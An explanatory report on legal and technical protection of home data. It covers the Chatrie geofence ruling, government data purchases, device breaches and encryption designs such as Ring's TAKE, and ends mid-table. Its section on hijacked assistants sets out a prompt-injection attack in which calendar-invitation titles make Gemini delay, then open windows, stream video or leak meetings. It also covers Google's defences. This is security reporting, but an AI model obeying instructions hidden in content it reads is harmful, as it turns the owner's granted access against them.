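One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and was taken towards a residential area right afterwards. He asked the trial judge to exclude the data. The judge found the warrant unconstitutional but allowed the evidence because police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The appeals judges later split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

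The U.S. Supreme Court settled that point on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, when six of the nine justices held that police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, found Chatrie's data more revealing than Carpenter's. Phone masts had placed Carpenter within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile, about 101 times a day. Location History could place a phone within 20 metres, typically 720 times a day, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Kagan added that people use Location History as a personal journal, which makes it more like their emails and photographs than a phone company's technical logs.

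The government argued that two hours of data reveal little. Kagan replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the Court had never made protection depend on how much police collect. In its leading wiretap case, *Katz v. United States* (1967), police had recorded only 18 minutes. She also thought it would be unworkable to let police take a set amount of data without a warrant. If the limit were six hours, it would be unclear whether they could ask for one morning and then, half an hour later, start on the afternoon.

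The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch Location History on, which only about a third of Google's account holders had done. Kagan pointed out that Google prompts people repeatedly and warns Android users that their devices won't work correctly without it. More broadly, she answered that nearly everything people do on a phone involves a similar choice, including sending an email or saving a photo. If that choice counted as sharing, the Fourth Amendment would protect very little of what is on a phone.

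Justice Samuel Alito dissented. He thought *Miller* decided the case, because Chatrie had let Google use his location for its own business in return for a service, much as a bank customer does. He also argued that two hours of location data centred on a credit union was very different from the long record in *Carpenter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with him on both points, though she did not object to *Carpenter* itself. Alito also complained that the ruling would probably not help Chatrie, since the good-faith rule would still apply, and that it concerned an obsolete procedure, since Google has moved location histories onto users' phones.

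Alito worried mainly about how far the ruling would extend. He asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. In a footnote, he observed that a company that runs phone plans, maps, payments and shopping has reasons to combine the data, which makes it harder to separate protected records from unprotected ones. The same is true of a company that runs doorbells, speakers and an email assistant.

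Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision a modest extension of *Carpenter* and describes Alito's warnings as overblown, while EFF expects it to have wide effects on other app data. The ruling is narrow, since it covers only phone location. But most of Kagan's reasons would apply equally to a private video or voice recording, and lower courts will have to decide whether to extend them to such recordings.

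### Whether the warrant was any good

The Court ruled that police needed a warrant, but they already had one in this case, so the justices sent it back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional, because police rather than a judge chose whom to examine more closely. Police first asked for further data on all 19 people and cut the list only because Google insisted. Even the shorter list exposed people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

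It is also unclear whether any geofence warrant can be valid. To find 19 phones, Google had to search the accounts of everyone who used Location History, and police had no particular reason to suspect any of them. EFF notes that another federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Fourth Amendment prohibits such warrants altogether.

The question matters beyond Google. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) cites the Starbucks app, which collects customers' precise locations with no stated limit on how long Starbucks may keep them. It also raises the possibility of challenges to warrants requiring Google to identify who searched for a certain phrase. A warrant for every Ring video recorded on the Hallorans' street at 10:30 would raise a similar problem, because police would search many households' recordings to find one car.

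### Can lawful observations add up to a search?

*Chatrie* concerned a single kind of record. AI agents can combine several kinds, each of which police may have obtained lawfully without a warrant. Suppose the detective looking for the blue sedan becomes curious about Joan. Denise has already shared the clip from her doorbell, the department's plate readers have recorded Joan's car on four Tuesdays, and the clinic lists its staff online. An agent could combine these records in minutes and report that a physical therapist visits the Hallorans every week.

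Under the mosaic argument, a combination like this can be a search even if no single piece of it is. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted the argument in 2010, in the GPS case that later reached the Supreme Court as *Jones*. It reasoned that a month of someone's journeys reveals habits that no single journey does, and that no stranger would observe all of those journeys. In *Jones*, five justices agreed in separate opinions that long-term GPS tracking could be a search, even of a car on public roads. In *Carpenter*, the Court relied on their reasoning.

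Critics object that courts can't say where the line falls. In a 2012 article, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, law professor Orin Kerr wrote that courts would have to decide how long the surveillance must last, which methods count and whether to add different methods together. Police need to know the answer before they act. If looking up one license plate record isn't a search but looking up a hundred is, an officer has to know at what number to stop and get a warrant.

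Under *Chatrie*, obtaining phone location for even a brief period counts as a search, so nobody has to decide how much is too much. But the Court reached that result by protecting a particular kind of record, which doesn't help with a collection of unprotected ones. Kagan's doubts about a six-hour allowance could also be used against the mosaic argument, because it's unclear whether the count of Joan's plate reads would start again each month or when a different police department made the request.

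Another part of Kagan's reasoning helps Joan more. She wrote that taking only a few hours of data doesn't make the intrusion smaller when officers can choose those hours from an "all-encompassing database". A court could apply this to a large plate-reader network and treat every query as a search, however few results it returned. That rule would be clear but very strict, since police would need a warrant to trace an ordinary stolen car. Courts allow searches without a warrant in emergencies, and Kagan confirmed that this still applies to phone location, but most plate searches aren't emergencies.

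Bankston and Soltani propose that a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of the surveillance by a factor of ten or more. This would also give courts a numerical test, but using an agent might or might not reduce the cost that much.

### The law applied to home records

| Record | Settled | Argued |
|---|---|---|
| Doorbell video | Police need no warrant for a clip the owner chooses to share | Whether the Constitution requires one when they get it from Ring |
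| Voice recordings | Police normally need a warrant to listen in on a private conversation | Whether a command to Alexa is information shared with Amazon |
| Message metadata | Police need no warrant under the Fourth Amendment for numbers dialled on a landline | Whether that rule extends to messaging apps |
| Plate reads | Noting one plate on a public road isn't a search | Whether searching months of reads from many cameras is |

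Denise would have a good argument that police need a warrant to get her video from Ring. Kagan included photographs among the things people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them, and a private video is much the same. But the case didn't require a ruling on photographs, so her remark doesn't bind lower courts. The government could also argue that the camera filmed only what anyone on the street could see.

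Joan is in a much weaker position than Denise, because people can't base a Fourth Amendment claim on a violation of somebody else's rights. If police obtained Denise's video unlawfully and used it to charge Joan, Joan probably couldn't have it excluded. She would have to show that the video invaded her own privacy, which would be difficult because she was standing on a doorstep in plain view.

Protection is strongest for what happens inside a home, which should help protect voice recordings. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that police need a warrant to read emails stored by a provider. But an Alexa user is speaking to Amazon's computers, so a prosecutor could compare a command to the deposit slip in *Miller*. The comparison doesn't work for a remark at dinner that the device recorded by mistake, since nobody meant to tell Amazon anything.

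Even a Nest thermostat's log may have some protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police searched a house when they pointed a heat sensor at it from outside, whether or not the sensor revealed anything intimate. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that an Illinois city conducted a search when it recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable because the city wasn't investigating crimes.

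Whether police need a warrant for message metadata is harder to predict. The delivery records for Denise's WhatsApp message to Irene closely resemble the dialled numbers in *Smith*, which the Court hasn't overruled. However, Kagan wrote that people don't share private information just by doing ordinary things on their phones. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not with her reasoning, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". Until the Court settles this, police can rely on *Smith*, although federal statutes require a court order for some metadata.

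For plate readers, the government can rely on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. In 2020, Massachusetts's highest court held that four plate readers on two bridges recorded too little to amount to a search, but that a large enough network could. It didn't say how many cameras that would take, and critics of the mosaic argument object to this uncertainty.

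### Buying what a warrant would cover

An agency can buy data instead of demanding it. An app with permission to read Greg's location can pass it to an advertising company, which sells it to a data broker, which sells it to the government. No judge reviews the sale, and Greg will probably never hear about it.

Much of what the public knows about these purchases comes from journalists, an inspector general and letters to Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat.

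| Agency | What it has bought | How this became known |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Phone location data | Statements to the Senate in 2023 and 2026 |
| ICE and CBP | Phone location data | Press reports in 2020 and an inspector general's report in 2023 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Phone location data, including from phones in the US | A memo to Wyden in 2021 |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Records of internet traffic, including within the US | A letter to Wyden, published in 2024 |

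In 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told senators that the bureau had bought location data derived from advertising in the past but, to his knowledge, was no longer doing so. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the FBI was telling the Senate that it does buy location data. The inspector general's report described a CBP employee who had used purchased location data to track colleagues, the same kind of misuse as with plate readers.

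Nobody outside the government has a complete list of the data it buys. In November, Sherman (2026) argued in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses it. The purchases in the table don't include doorbell video or voice recordings, but they do include the movements of phones, which are usually at their owners' homes overnight.

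The Defense Intelligence Agency said in its 2021 memo that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. The reasoning is that the police in *Carpenter* forced a company to hand over records, whereas a broker sells willingly and would sell the same data to an advertiser. Opponents reply that the government learns just as much about Greg either way, and that a constitutional right shouldn't disappear because an agency can buy the data.

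*Chatrie* didn't involve a purchase, so whether the government needs a warrant to buy data remains an open question, and both sides can quote the opinion. Early in it, Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location data, which describes a court order better than a purchase. Elsewhere she wrote that they do so when they "acquire" it, and she rejected the idea that phone users give companies information that can be "freely passed on to the government".

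Gorsuch's approach might apply more directly to data purchases. He treated location history as the user's property, and considered both the police's order to Google and their examination of the data to be searches. But he based this partly on Google's agreement with its users, in which Google described the data as theirs and promised to guard it against unauthorised disclosure. The maker of a weather app has made no such promise if the app's terms allow it to sell location data.

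Brokers usually sell data without names, and AI agents make it more useful because they can try to identify the people in it. In *Chatrie*, the police had to go back to Google for the names, which was a separate step under the warrant. An agency with an agent like the one Thees and colleagues tested on location traces could try to find the names itself. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was partly about whether AI companies should permit such analysis of Americans' data.

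### The bills in Congress and Section 702

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, the best-known attempt to restrict government data purchases, would stop agencies from buying data from brokers if they would otherwise need a court order to get it. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana passed restrictions on police purchases of data in 2025. Privacy groups were still asking Congress for a federal ban in November 2026.

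They want to attach it to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The law can also reach families like the Hallorans, though it isn't aimed at them. If Denise emailed a cousin in Toronto whom the NSA was monitoring, the agency could collect her side of the exchange too. The FBI could then search the collected messages for her name. The main reform privacy groups want is a warrant requirement for such searches.

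Section 702 expired in June 2026 after members of both parties blocked a temporary extension, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). A month later, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers were in no hurry to renew it. They could wait because surveillance hadn't stopped. Existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

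Congress had not renewed the law by 20 November. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took office, while Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. On 12 November, Demand Progress and 26 other groups asked congressional leaders not to add a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). In the same document, Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute said any renewal should include a warrant requirement and a ban on buying Americans' data from brokers. The court orders last more than two months into the new Congress, so its members could write those reforms before collection has to stop.

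### European law

European Union law has no third-party doctrine. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data no matter who holds it, and a 2016 directive requires police to have a legal basis for each use they make of it. Buying data and combining it with other records both count as uses, so police can't avoid the rules by buying from a broker. In practice, police have to justify combining records even if they obtained each one lawfully, which is a different way of dealing with the mosaic problem.

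Five years before *Chatrie*, the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Prokuratuur*, a 2021 case from Estonia. The court held that police need approval from a court or an independent body before they obtain phone location and traffic data that reveals details of someone's private life, even if the data covers only a short period. It allowed such access only for serious crime and serious threats to public security, and ruled that a prosecutor in charge of the investigation isn't independent enough to approve it.

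Joan would have more rights in Europe as well. The same court held in 2014 that data protection law applies to a home camera that films the street, so a visitor can ask the owner for access to a recording or object to it. These protections are weaker against intelligence agencies, because EU countries are responsible for their own national security and much of that work falls outside EU law.

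## What have breaches and hijacked assistants exposed?

The Fourth Amendment restrains police and other government agencies, but it doesn't protect people from hackers, curious employees or server faults, all of which have let strangers see inside homes. In one of the best-documented cases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, accused Ring in May 2023 of letting staff watch customers' videos and of protecting accounts so poorly that hackers got into about 55,000 of them. Ring settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

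### Employees with access

According to the FTC, any Ring employee or contractor could open customers' private videos. Over several months, one employee viewed thousands of recordings from women's cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, and stopped only after a colleague found out. Ring later restricted access, but it couldn't work out how many other people had viewed videos inappropriately because it hadn't kept track of who watched which recordings. The FTC also said that until January 2018 Ring hadn't properly told customers that staff reviewed their videos, partly to train its software.

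Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds. The FTC later sent 117,044 payments, averaging about $48 each. Ring also had to delete videos and face data it had obtained before 2018, and anything it had built from them, such as algorithms.

### Recordings that survived deletion

On the same day, the FTC announced a case against Amazon that involved no stolen data. The complaint was that Amazon kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it didn't delete every transcript. The FTC said Amazon removed files from some databases but left them in others, and kept some location data that users had asked it to delete.

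More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC (2023), a privacy group. The number whose parents requested a deletion that failed must be much smaller. Amazon agreed to a $25 million penalty, and, according to the Department of Justice, a court order required it to find and delete inactive child profiles.

The case matters for breaches because a family can't protect a copy it doesn't know about. If Denise had deleted one of Beth's Alexa requests when Beth was ten, an employee could still have read a transcript left in a second database, or a hacker could have stolen it.

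### Weak and reused passwords

Most of the hackers in the Ring case used credential stuffing (trying email addresses and passwords stolen from one company on accounts at another) or brute force (having a program guess passwords until one works), so they didn't need to break into Ring's own systems. The FTC said Ring suffered several credential-stuffing attacks in 2017 and 2018 but didn't introduce common protections, such as multifactor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity, like a code sent to a phone), until 2019, and then implemented them poorly.

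The hackers could watch live and stored video and see customers' profiles. Some also talked through the cameras, shouting racist abuse at children and threatening to hurt one family unless it paid a ransom.

Credential stuffing is a simple kind of record linkage, with the email address as the shared field. If Denise used the same password for a shoe shop and for Ring, a stranger with the shop's stolen customer list could watch her porch, even though the list itself contains no video of anybody's home.

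The largest known case of this kind in 2025 was in South Korea. That December, police announced the arrest of four people over the hacking of 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses, according to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025). Footage from the cameras was used to make sexually exploitative videos. Financial News reported that many of the cameras had passwords made of repeated characters or simple sequences. Police also arrested three people for buying or viewing the material and asked regulators to block the websites that carried it.

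The Independent's *South Korea police say 120,000 home cameras hacked for 'sexploitation' recordings* reports that one of the two main suspects allegedly hacked 63,000 cameras and the other 70,000. Those figures add up to more than 120,000, so the two probably hacked some of the same cameras. The first suspect sold 545 videos for 35 million won, or about $24,000.

Since April 2024, British law has required makers of connected devices to give each one a unique password or let the owner set one. The United States has no mandatory minimum security standard for such devices, according to a policy specialist at Consumer Reports.

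### A server that confused its customers

A company can also expose video by accident. In February 2024, a fault at Amazon's cloud service knocked Wyze cameras offline for several hours. Wyze told customers in its *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024) that when the cameras came back, about 13,000 users received thumbnails from other people's cameras, and 1,504 of them tapped on one. Most taps only enlarged the picture, but some may have played the video.

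Wyze blamed outside software it had recently added to speed up its system. When all the cameras reconnected at once, the software mixed up which device belonged to which user. This was a false match, in the sense used earlier, inside the company's own database. Wyze added another check before it shows anyone a video and stopped using the software to decide who owns a camera.

A customer could have done nothing to prevent this. A strong password doesn't help if the server sends the video to the wrong person.

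### One flaw, every customer

The breaches that exposed the most devices came from flaws in a manufacturer's central systems. In March 2021 a hacker accessed more than 150,000 live cameras sold by Verkada, whose customers include schools and hospitals. The FTC said the hacker could see patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, and also get addresses, audio recordings and customers' Wi-Fi passwords. It blamed weak passwords within the company, poor encryption and a lack of network controls.

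Verkada disputes how much the hacker saw. It found no evidence that the hacker had opened any cameras beyond some of those belonging to 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*. This is compatible with the number of cameras within the hacker's reach, because it counts only customers whose cameras the hacker is known to have entered. Verkada had to set up a security programme with outside audits and pay a $2.95 million fine, though the fine was for sending spam, not for the breach.

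In 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg's *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026) describes how he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw to the technology site The Verge. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* quotes a post from 11 February confirming that DJI had fixed the flaw, though the post puts the number of robots at over 10,000.

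Lichtenberg takes the episode as a sign that AI tools let people with less technical knowledge find such flaws. Azdoufal isn't a good example of that, because he writes software for a living. But he found the flaw by accident while trying to play with a vacuum cleaner, and an AI assistant did the tedious part of the work.

Azdoufal then found a larger problem at Meari Technology, a Chinese company that makes baby monitors and cameras for several other brands. Intruders could have reached video, stored photos, email addresses and location data from up to 1.1 million devices, according to Consumer Reports' *Report Sparks Security Concerns About Meari Technology Baby Monitors*. Meari said it had fixed the worst flaw, but owners also need to update their devices, and it isn't clear that every model can be updated. The company told Consumer Reports that its products for the US market carried no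 such risk. Consumer Reports couldn't check this because Meari hadn't provided a list of the affected brands by publication, despite repeated requests.

Hackers who stole a single Flock plate reader got only the 1.6 million images stored on it. In *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy*, Sinkewicz (2026) cites an expert who says the hackers didn't breach Flock's cloud network.

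### More video than anyone can watch

In several of these cases, the intruders had access to far more than they used. The South Korean suspect with 63,000 cameras sold 545 videos, fewer than one for every hundred cameras. We don't know how much other footage the suspect watched, but nobody could have watched it all. Most of the exposed households were probably protected because an intruder would have had to sit through so much dull footage from other homes.

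AI agents weaken this practical obscurity against thieves as well as police, since a hacker could use one to search 63,000 cameras for a bedroom, a safe or an elderly person living alone. None of the cases above involved such a search. Judging a breach by the number of cameras a hacker could reach used to exaggerate the harm, but it may become more accurate.

### Theft from a data broker

Stolen video is often disturbing by itself. Stolen location data usually isn't, until somebody combines it with something else.

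In January 2025 a hacker posted a sample of more than 30 million location points from Gravy Analytics, an American broker of phone location data. The points had come from ordinary phone apps. Gravy's parent company, Unacast, told Norway's data protection authority that someone had got into its cloud storage with a misappropriated access key. Weeks earlier, the FTC had moved to restrict Gravy over its sale of data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches. Gravy also owned Venntel, which had sold location data to ICE and CBP.

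A file like this identifies phones by number, so a thief would need a second list, such as a residential directory, to match them to names. Once the thief had linked a phone to Greg, every row for that phone would be about him, including any that recorded a visit to a divorce lawyer or a casino.

In the Swiss test described earlier, running the agent cost $2.24 a person. At that price, a blackmailer could run one on 10,000 phones for about $22,000, without choosing a victim in advance. If it did as well as it did in Switzerland, it would name about 4,200 of the phones' owners.

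### Cases where somebody joined the records

The French security researcher Baptiste Robert used the Gravy sample to follow one phone from New York to a home in Tennessee. He was demonstrating the danger, but others have matched similar records to expose or hurt someone.

In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, reported that a senior American priest had used the gay dating app Grindr. It relied on commercially available phone data that contained no names. The site linked one phone to the priest by matching its movements with his home and other places he was known to stay, and he resigned. This data was sold, but the same method could be used on stolen data.

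In the clearest criminal case, US prosecutors charged two men in December 2022 over a series of attacks two years earlier on people with Ring doorbell cameras. According to the indictment, the men broke into people's Yahoo email accounts and checked which of the owners also had Ring cameras. They then made false emergency calls that sent armed police to those owners' homes, and streamed the response live from the doorbells.

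Both cases happened before capable AI agents existed. People did the matching for a small number of targets, which is probably why the targets were either prominent or unlucky.

The Meari flaws show how the same thing could happen on a larger scale. Beardsley (2026), in *Meari OpenAPI device status IDOR*, explains that Meari's server gave out the internet address of any camera without checking whether the person asking owned it. Another flaw revealed the cameras' identifying numbers. Someone with both could have mapped many cameras and picked out wealthy or vulnerable households. An internet address usually points to a town or district rather than a house, so the attacker would have needed another record, perhaps one of the exposed email addresses, to find the family. Beardsley doesn't report that anyone used the flaws this way.

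### Taking over the assistant

Each of these attackers had to get into the records and then interpret them. An attacker who controls a household's AI assistant can skip both steps, because the assistant already has access to the records and can interpret them.

Attackers usually hijack an AI agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads. This works because a language model receives its owner's request and that content together, as one piece of text. If an email contains a sentence that looks like an order, the model may follow it. The attacker doesn't need the owner's password and may not need special equipment, only a way to get text to the assistant.

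Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested this on Google's Gemini, using their own accounts and home devices. Their main attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title.
2. The victim asks Gemini what is coming up this week, and Gemini reads the title along with the real events.
3. The instructions tell Gemini to do nothing until the victim says something ordinary, such as "thanks".
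4. The victim thanks Gemini, which then carries out the attacker's order.

The delay in the third step got around one of Google's protections. Gemini uses separate agents for the calendar, email and home devices, and a main model coordinates them. Google had blocked the calendar agent from calling the home agent. But the calendar agent passed the title to the main model as part of its answer, and the main model could call any agent. By the time the victim said "thanks", the main model was treating the attacker's words as part of the conversation.

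Nassi and colleagues scored each attack by how much harm it could do and how easy it was. They then estimated how much a set of defences would reduce the risk.

| What Gemini did | Risk | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a window in the home | Critical | Medium |
| Turned on the boiler | High | Low |
| Switched on the lights | High | Low |
| Streamed the user's video to the attacker over Zoom | Critical | Medium |
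| Sent the attacker the subject of an email | Critical | Medium |
| Sent the attacker the titles of six meetings | Very high | Medium |
| Revealed the phone's approximate location | High | Low |
| Deleted a calendar event | Medium | Very low |

The paper counts 14 attack scenarios and rates ten of them high or worse. The researchers didn't carry out every one. For disinformation they relied on an earlier demonstration by others, and they described how a self-spreading worm could work but didn't release one. Their videos of successful attacks show that Gemini could be hijacked, but the researchers didn't measure how often attempts succeed.

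The attacker needs the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar has to accept the invitation. Some calendars show invitations only from senders the owner knows. Nassi and colleagues point out that this does little to stop a spouse, a boss or a former friend, who may have the strongest reasons to spy on someone.

Suppose one of Greg's cousins is in a dispute with him over Irene's money and wants to show that she is too ill to manage it. Under the conditions of the 2025 test, the cousin could have sent Greg an invitation and waited for him to ask Gemini about his week. If his calendar had an entry reading "Mum, physical therapy", Gemini would have sent it to the cousin. This would have been easier than breaking into the doorbell and matching the clips with the clinic's emails.

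### Google's repairs

The researchers told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025 and gave it 90 days to respond before they published. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) described five layers of protection. Google trained separate models to spot malicious instructions in emails and files. It surrounded the content with reminders to Gemini to stick to the user's task. It blocked suspicious links and some outside images, made Gemini ask the user before certain risky actions, and began telling users when it had stopped an attack. Google also said it had trained Gemini itself on examples of attacks to make it more resistant to them.

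In a statement printed in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its live products. Google also said it had tested its new defences thoroughly and put them in place for all users before publication.

Asking the user is the most dependable of the five defences for home devices, because it doesn't require the software to recognise an attack. If Gemini has to ask Greg whether to open a window he never mentioned, he will probably refuse. Asking gives less protection against leaks, since an assistant can't ask permission every time it reads a calendar, and people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading.

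For the estimates in the last column of the table, Nassi and colleagues assumed that an AI expert with a cluster of powerful computers would need several months to beat a full set of defences. In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported another attack by calendar invitation, which made Gemini write summaries of the victim's private meetings into a new event. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the hidden text as simple. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research said the attack got past protections that Google had added after the earlier one. Google's defences weren't identical to the set the researchers had proposed, so this isn't a direct test of their estimate, but it suggests that a determined attacker may not need months and a computer cluster.

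Google blocked the new attack as well. In April, Gavish (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google now generates variations on each known attack, retrains its defences on them and measures the results with and without each defence. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini succeed less often than before, but gives no figures, so a household deciding whether to connect a front-door lock can't tell whether one attack in a hundred gets through or one in a million.

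### Does an assistant undo end-to-end encryption?

Until about 2011, most connected devices uploaded their data in a form that the company, a hacker or a court could read. *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) traces the change to messaging apps such as Signal, iMessage and WhatsApp, which began to encrypt private messages end to end by default. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, believes AI agents could reverse that change. In November 2025 she called them an "existential threat" to secure messaging (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*).

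An encrypted message is readable on the phones at each end, so an assistant that reads the screen or has permission to open the messaging app can read it too. In The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, Whittaker argues that agents need almost complete access to someone's digital life to be useful, and that this is incompatible with end-to-end encryption by design. She accuses operating-system makers of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy by building agents into the system underneath the app.

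Prompt injection strengthens Whittaker's argument. An agent holds what it is working on in its context window, the text the model can consider at once. If that includes Signal messages, an attacker who hijacks the agent could get them without breaking the encryption. Whittaker said in January 2026 that in that case "our encryption no longer matters," as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Agents 'Perilous' for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026).

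Whittaker's main example is Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in 2024. It regularly takes pictures of the screen so that users can search for things they have seen, and the pictures can include Signal messages. Whittaker told 404 Media that it amounted to a "plaintext honeypot", a store of readable text that would attract thieves. After the criticism, Microsoft made Recall opt-in. The version it released more widely in 2025 also encrypted the pictures on the computer and required users to prove their identity before opening them. Signal wasn't satisfied, and changed its Windows app so that Recall would capture a blank window.

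Microsoft says, in essence, that the user decides and the data stays on the user's machine. Apple and Google make similar arguments for AI features that run on the phone. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the companies are reading people's messages, since a picture that never leaves the computer isn't available to Microsoft's staff or to police who serve an order on Microsoft. It is a weaker reply to the danger of hijacking, because in the Gemini attacks the attacker used the permission the owner had given the assistant to read the calendar.

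Whittaker's claim that encryption no longer matters is too broad. If Denise let an assistant read her WhatsApp messages, Meta's servers and anyone tapping the network still couldn't read them. An attacker would have to hijack assistants household by household instead of breaking into one central store. That is harder, although Nassi and colleagues note that sending the same invitation to more people takes almost no extra effort.

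Consent is a harder problem for the system makers because a conversation involves at least two people. Irene might use WhatsApp because it is encrypted, and refuse to have an assistant on her own phone. But when she messages Denise about how the physical therapy went, the settings on Denise's phone determine whether an assistant can read the message, and Irene has no way to find out from WhatsApp whether one can.

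## How far do encryption and deletion protect home data?

Meta can't read Irene's WhatsApp message because it never has the key. Video is harder to protect from a camera company this way because the company sells features that require its software to analyze the footage. If Ring can't decrypt Denise's clips from last week, it can't search them for a "blue sedan." Camera makers have dealt with this conflict in four main ways, which differ in what the company can read or hand over, and when.

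| Design | What the company can read | What it can give police | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud encryption | All stored video until it disappears from the servers | Readable video | No features |
| Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE) | Video from the last 24 hours, and older video while the owner's app supplies a key | Encrypted video and account details, according to Ring | Old video, if the owner loses every means of recovering the key |
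| End-to-end encryption | The time of each recording, but no video | Encrypted video and account details | On Ring cameras, video search, descriptions, cloud alerts and shared access |
| Storage at home | No video, if the camera uploads none | Account details | The video, if a burglar takes the device that stores it |

Under ordinary encryption, the company can sometimes read a video after the owner thinks it is gone, as the Guthrie recovery showed. Ring is now replacing ordinary encryption with TAKE.

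### How TAKE works

Ring's technical white paper *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (TAKE), dated 26 August 2026, describes a system built on Messaging Layer Security, an open standard for encrypted groups. Every member's device holds keys, and the group changes its keys when someone joins or leaves. Ring sets up one such group for each camera. The Hallorans' doorbell is one member and Denise's phone is another. TAKE adds a "cloud member" that represents Ring's servers.

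The cloud member can get the keys to the video, but it can't add other members or change the encryption settings. Only Denise's app or browser can add or remove the cloud member. If she chooses end-to-end encryption, the system stays the same except that her app removes the cloud member and the group moves to new keys that Ring doesn't have.

The group's devices calculate the keys in stages:

root key → 24-hour key → 1-hour key → 5-minute key

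Each arrow is a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Someone with a one-hour key can work out the twelve five-minute keys below it, but someone with a five-minute key can't work out the one-hour key above it. The camera encrypts each frame with the current five-minute key, so a day of video uses 288 keys. A thief who stole one of them could decrypt at most five minutes of one camera's video.

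Ring manages its copy of the keys in a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment that releases keys only to approved software. The enclave has no permanent storage, and employees cannot log in to it. It can unlock the stored key material only after proving that it is running the exact software Ring approved. When a feature such as Video Search needs to process Denise's clip, the service running it requests the key to those few minutes of video from the enclave.

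Once a key is 24 hours old, Ring runs the stored secret used to derive it through a one-way function, overwrites the secret with the result and keeps no backup. Nobody can then work backwards to the expired key. If the deletion runs late, the enclave still does not release keys from outside the permitted period.

If every copy of a video is encrypted with the same key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable, including any the company has forgotten. Finding every copy is a common problem with deletion, and the FTC accused Amazon of missing some when it deleted Alexa data. But destroying the key doesn't affect information that Ring has already extracted from the video and stored separately.

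Denise's phone keeps its own keys, so she can still watch old clips. When she replays one, her app sends Ring a key so that Ring can adjust the video for her connection. The app also sends keys when she shares a clip or turns on a feature that needs past recordings. Ring says its servers can't request a key and that they discard each one when the processing ends. The key the app sends covers the whole period Denise wants to look through. For a long stretch of video, the app could send a one-hour or 24-hour key, which would open more than the clip she ends up watching.

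### One clip over a week

Joan rings the Hallorans' bell at 10:30 on Tuesday. The table shows what happens to the recording on three kinds of camera, assuming Denise uses Ring's cloud features wherever they are available.

| Time | Newer camera with TAKE | Older camera with TAKE | Camera in end-to-end mode |
|---|---|---|---|
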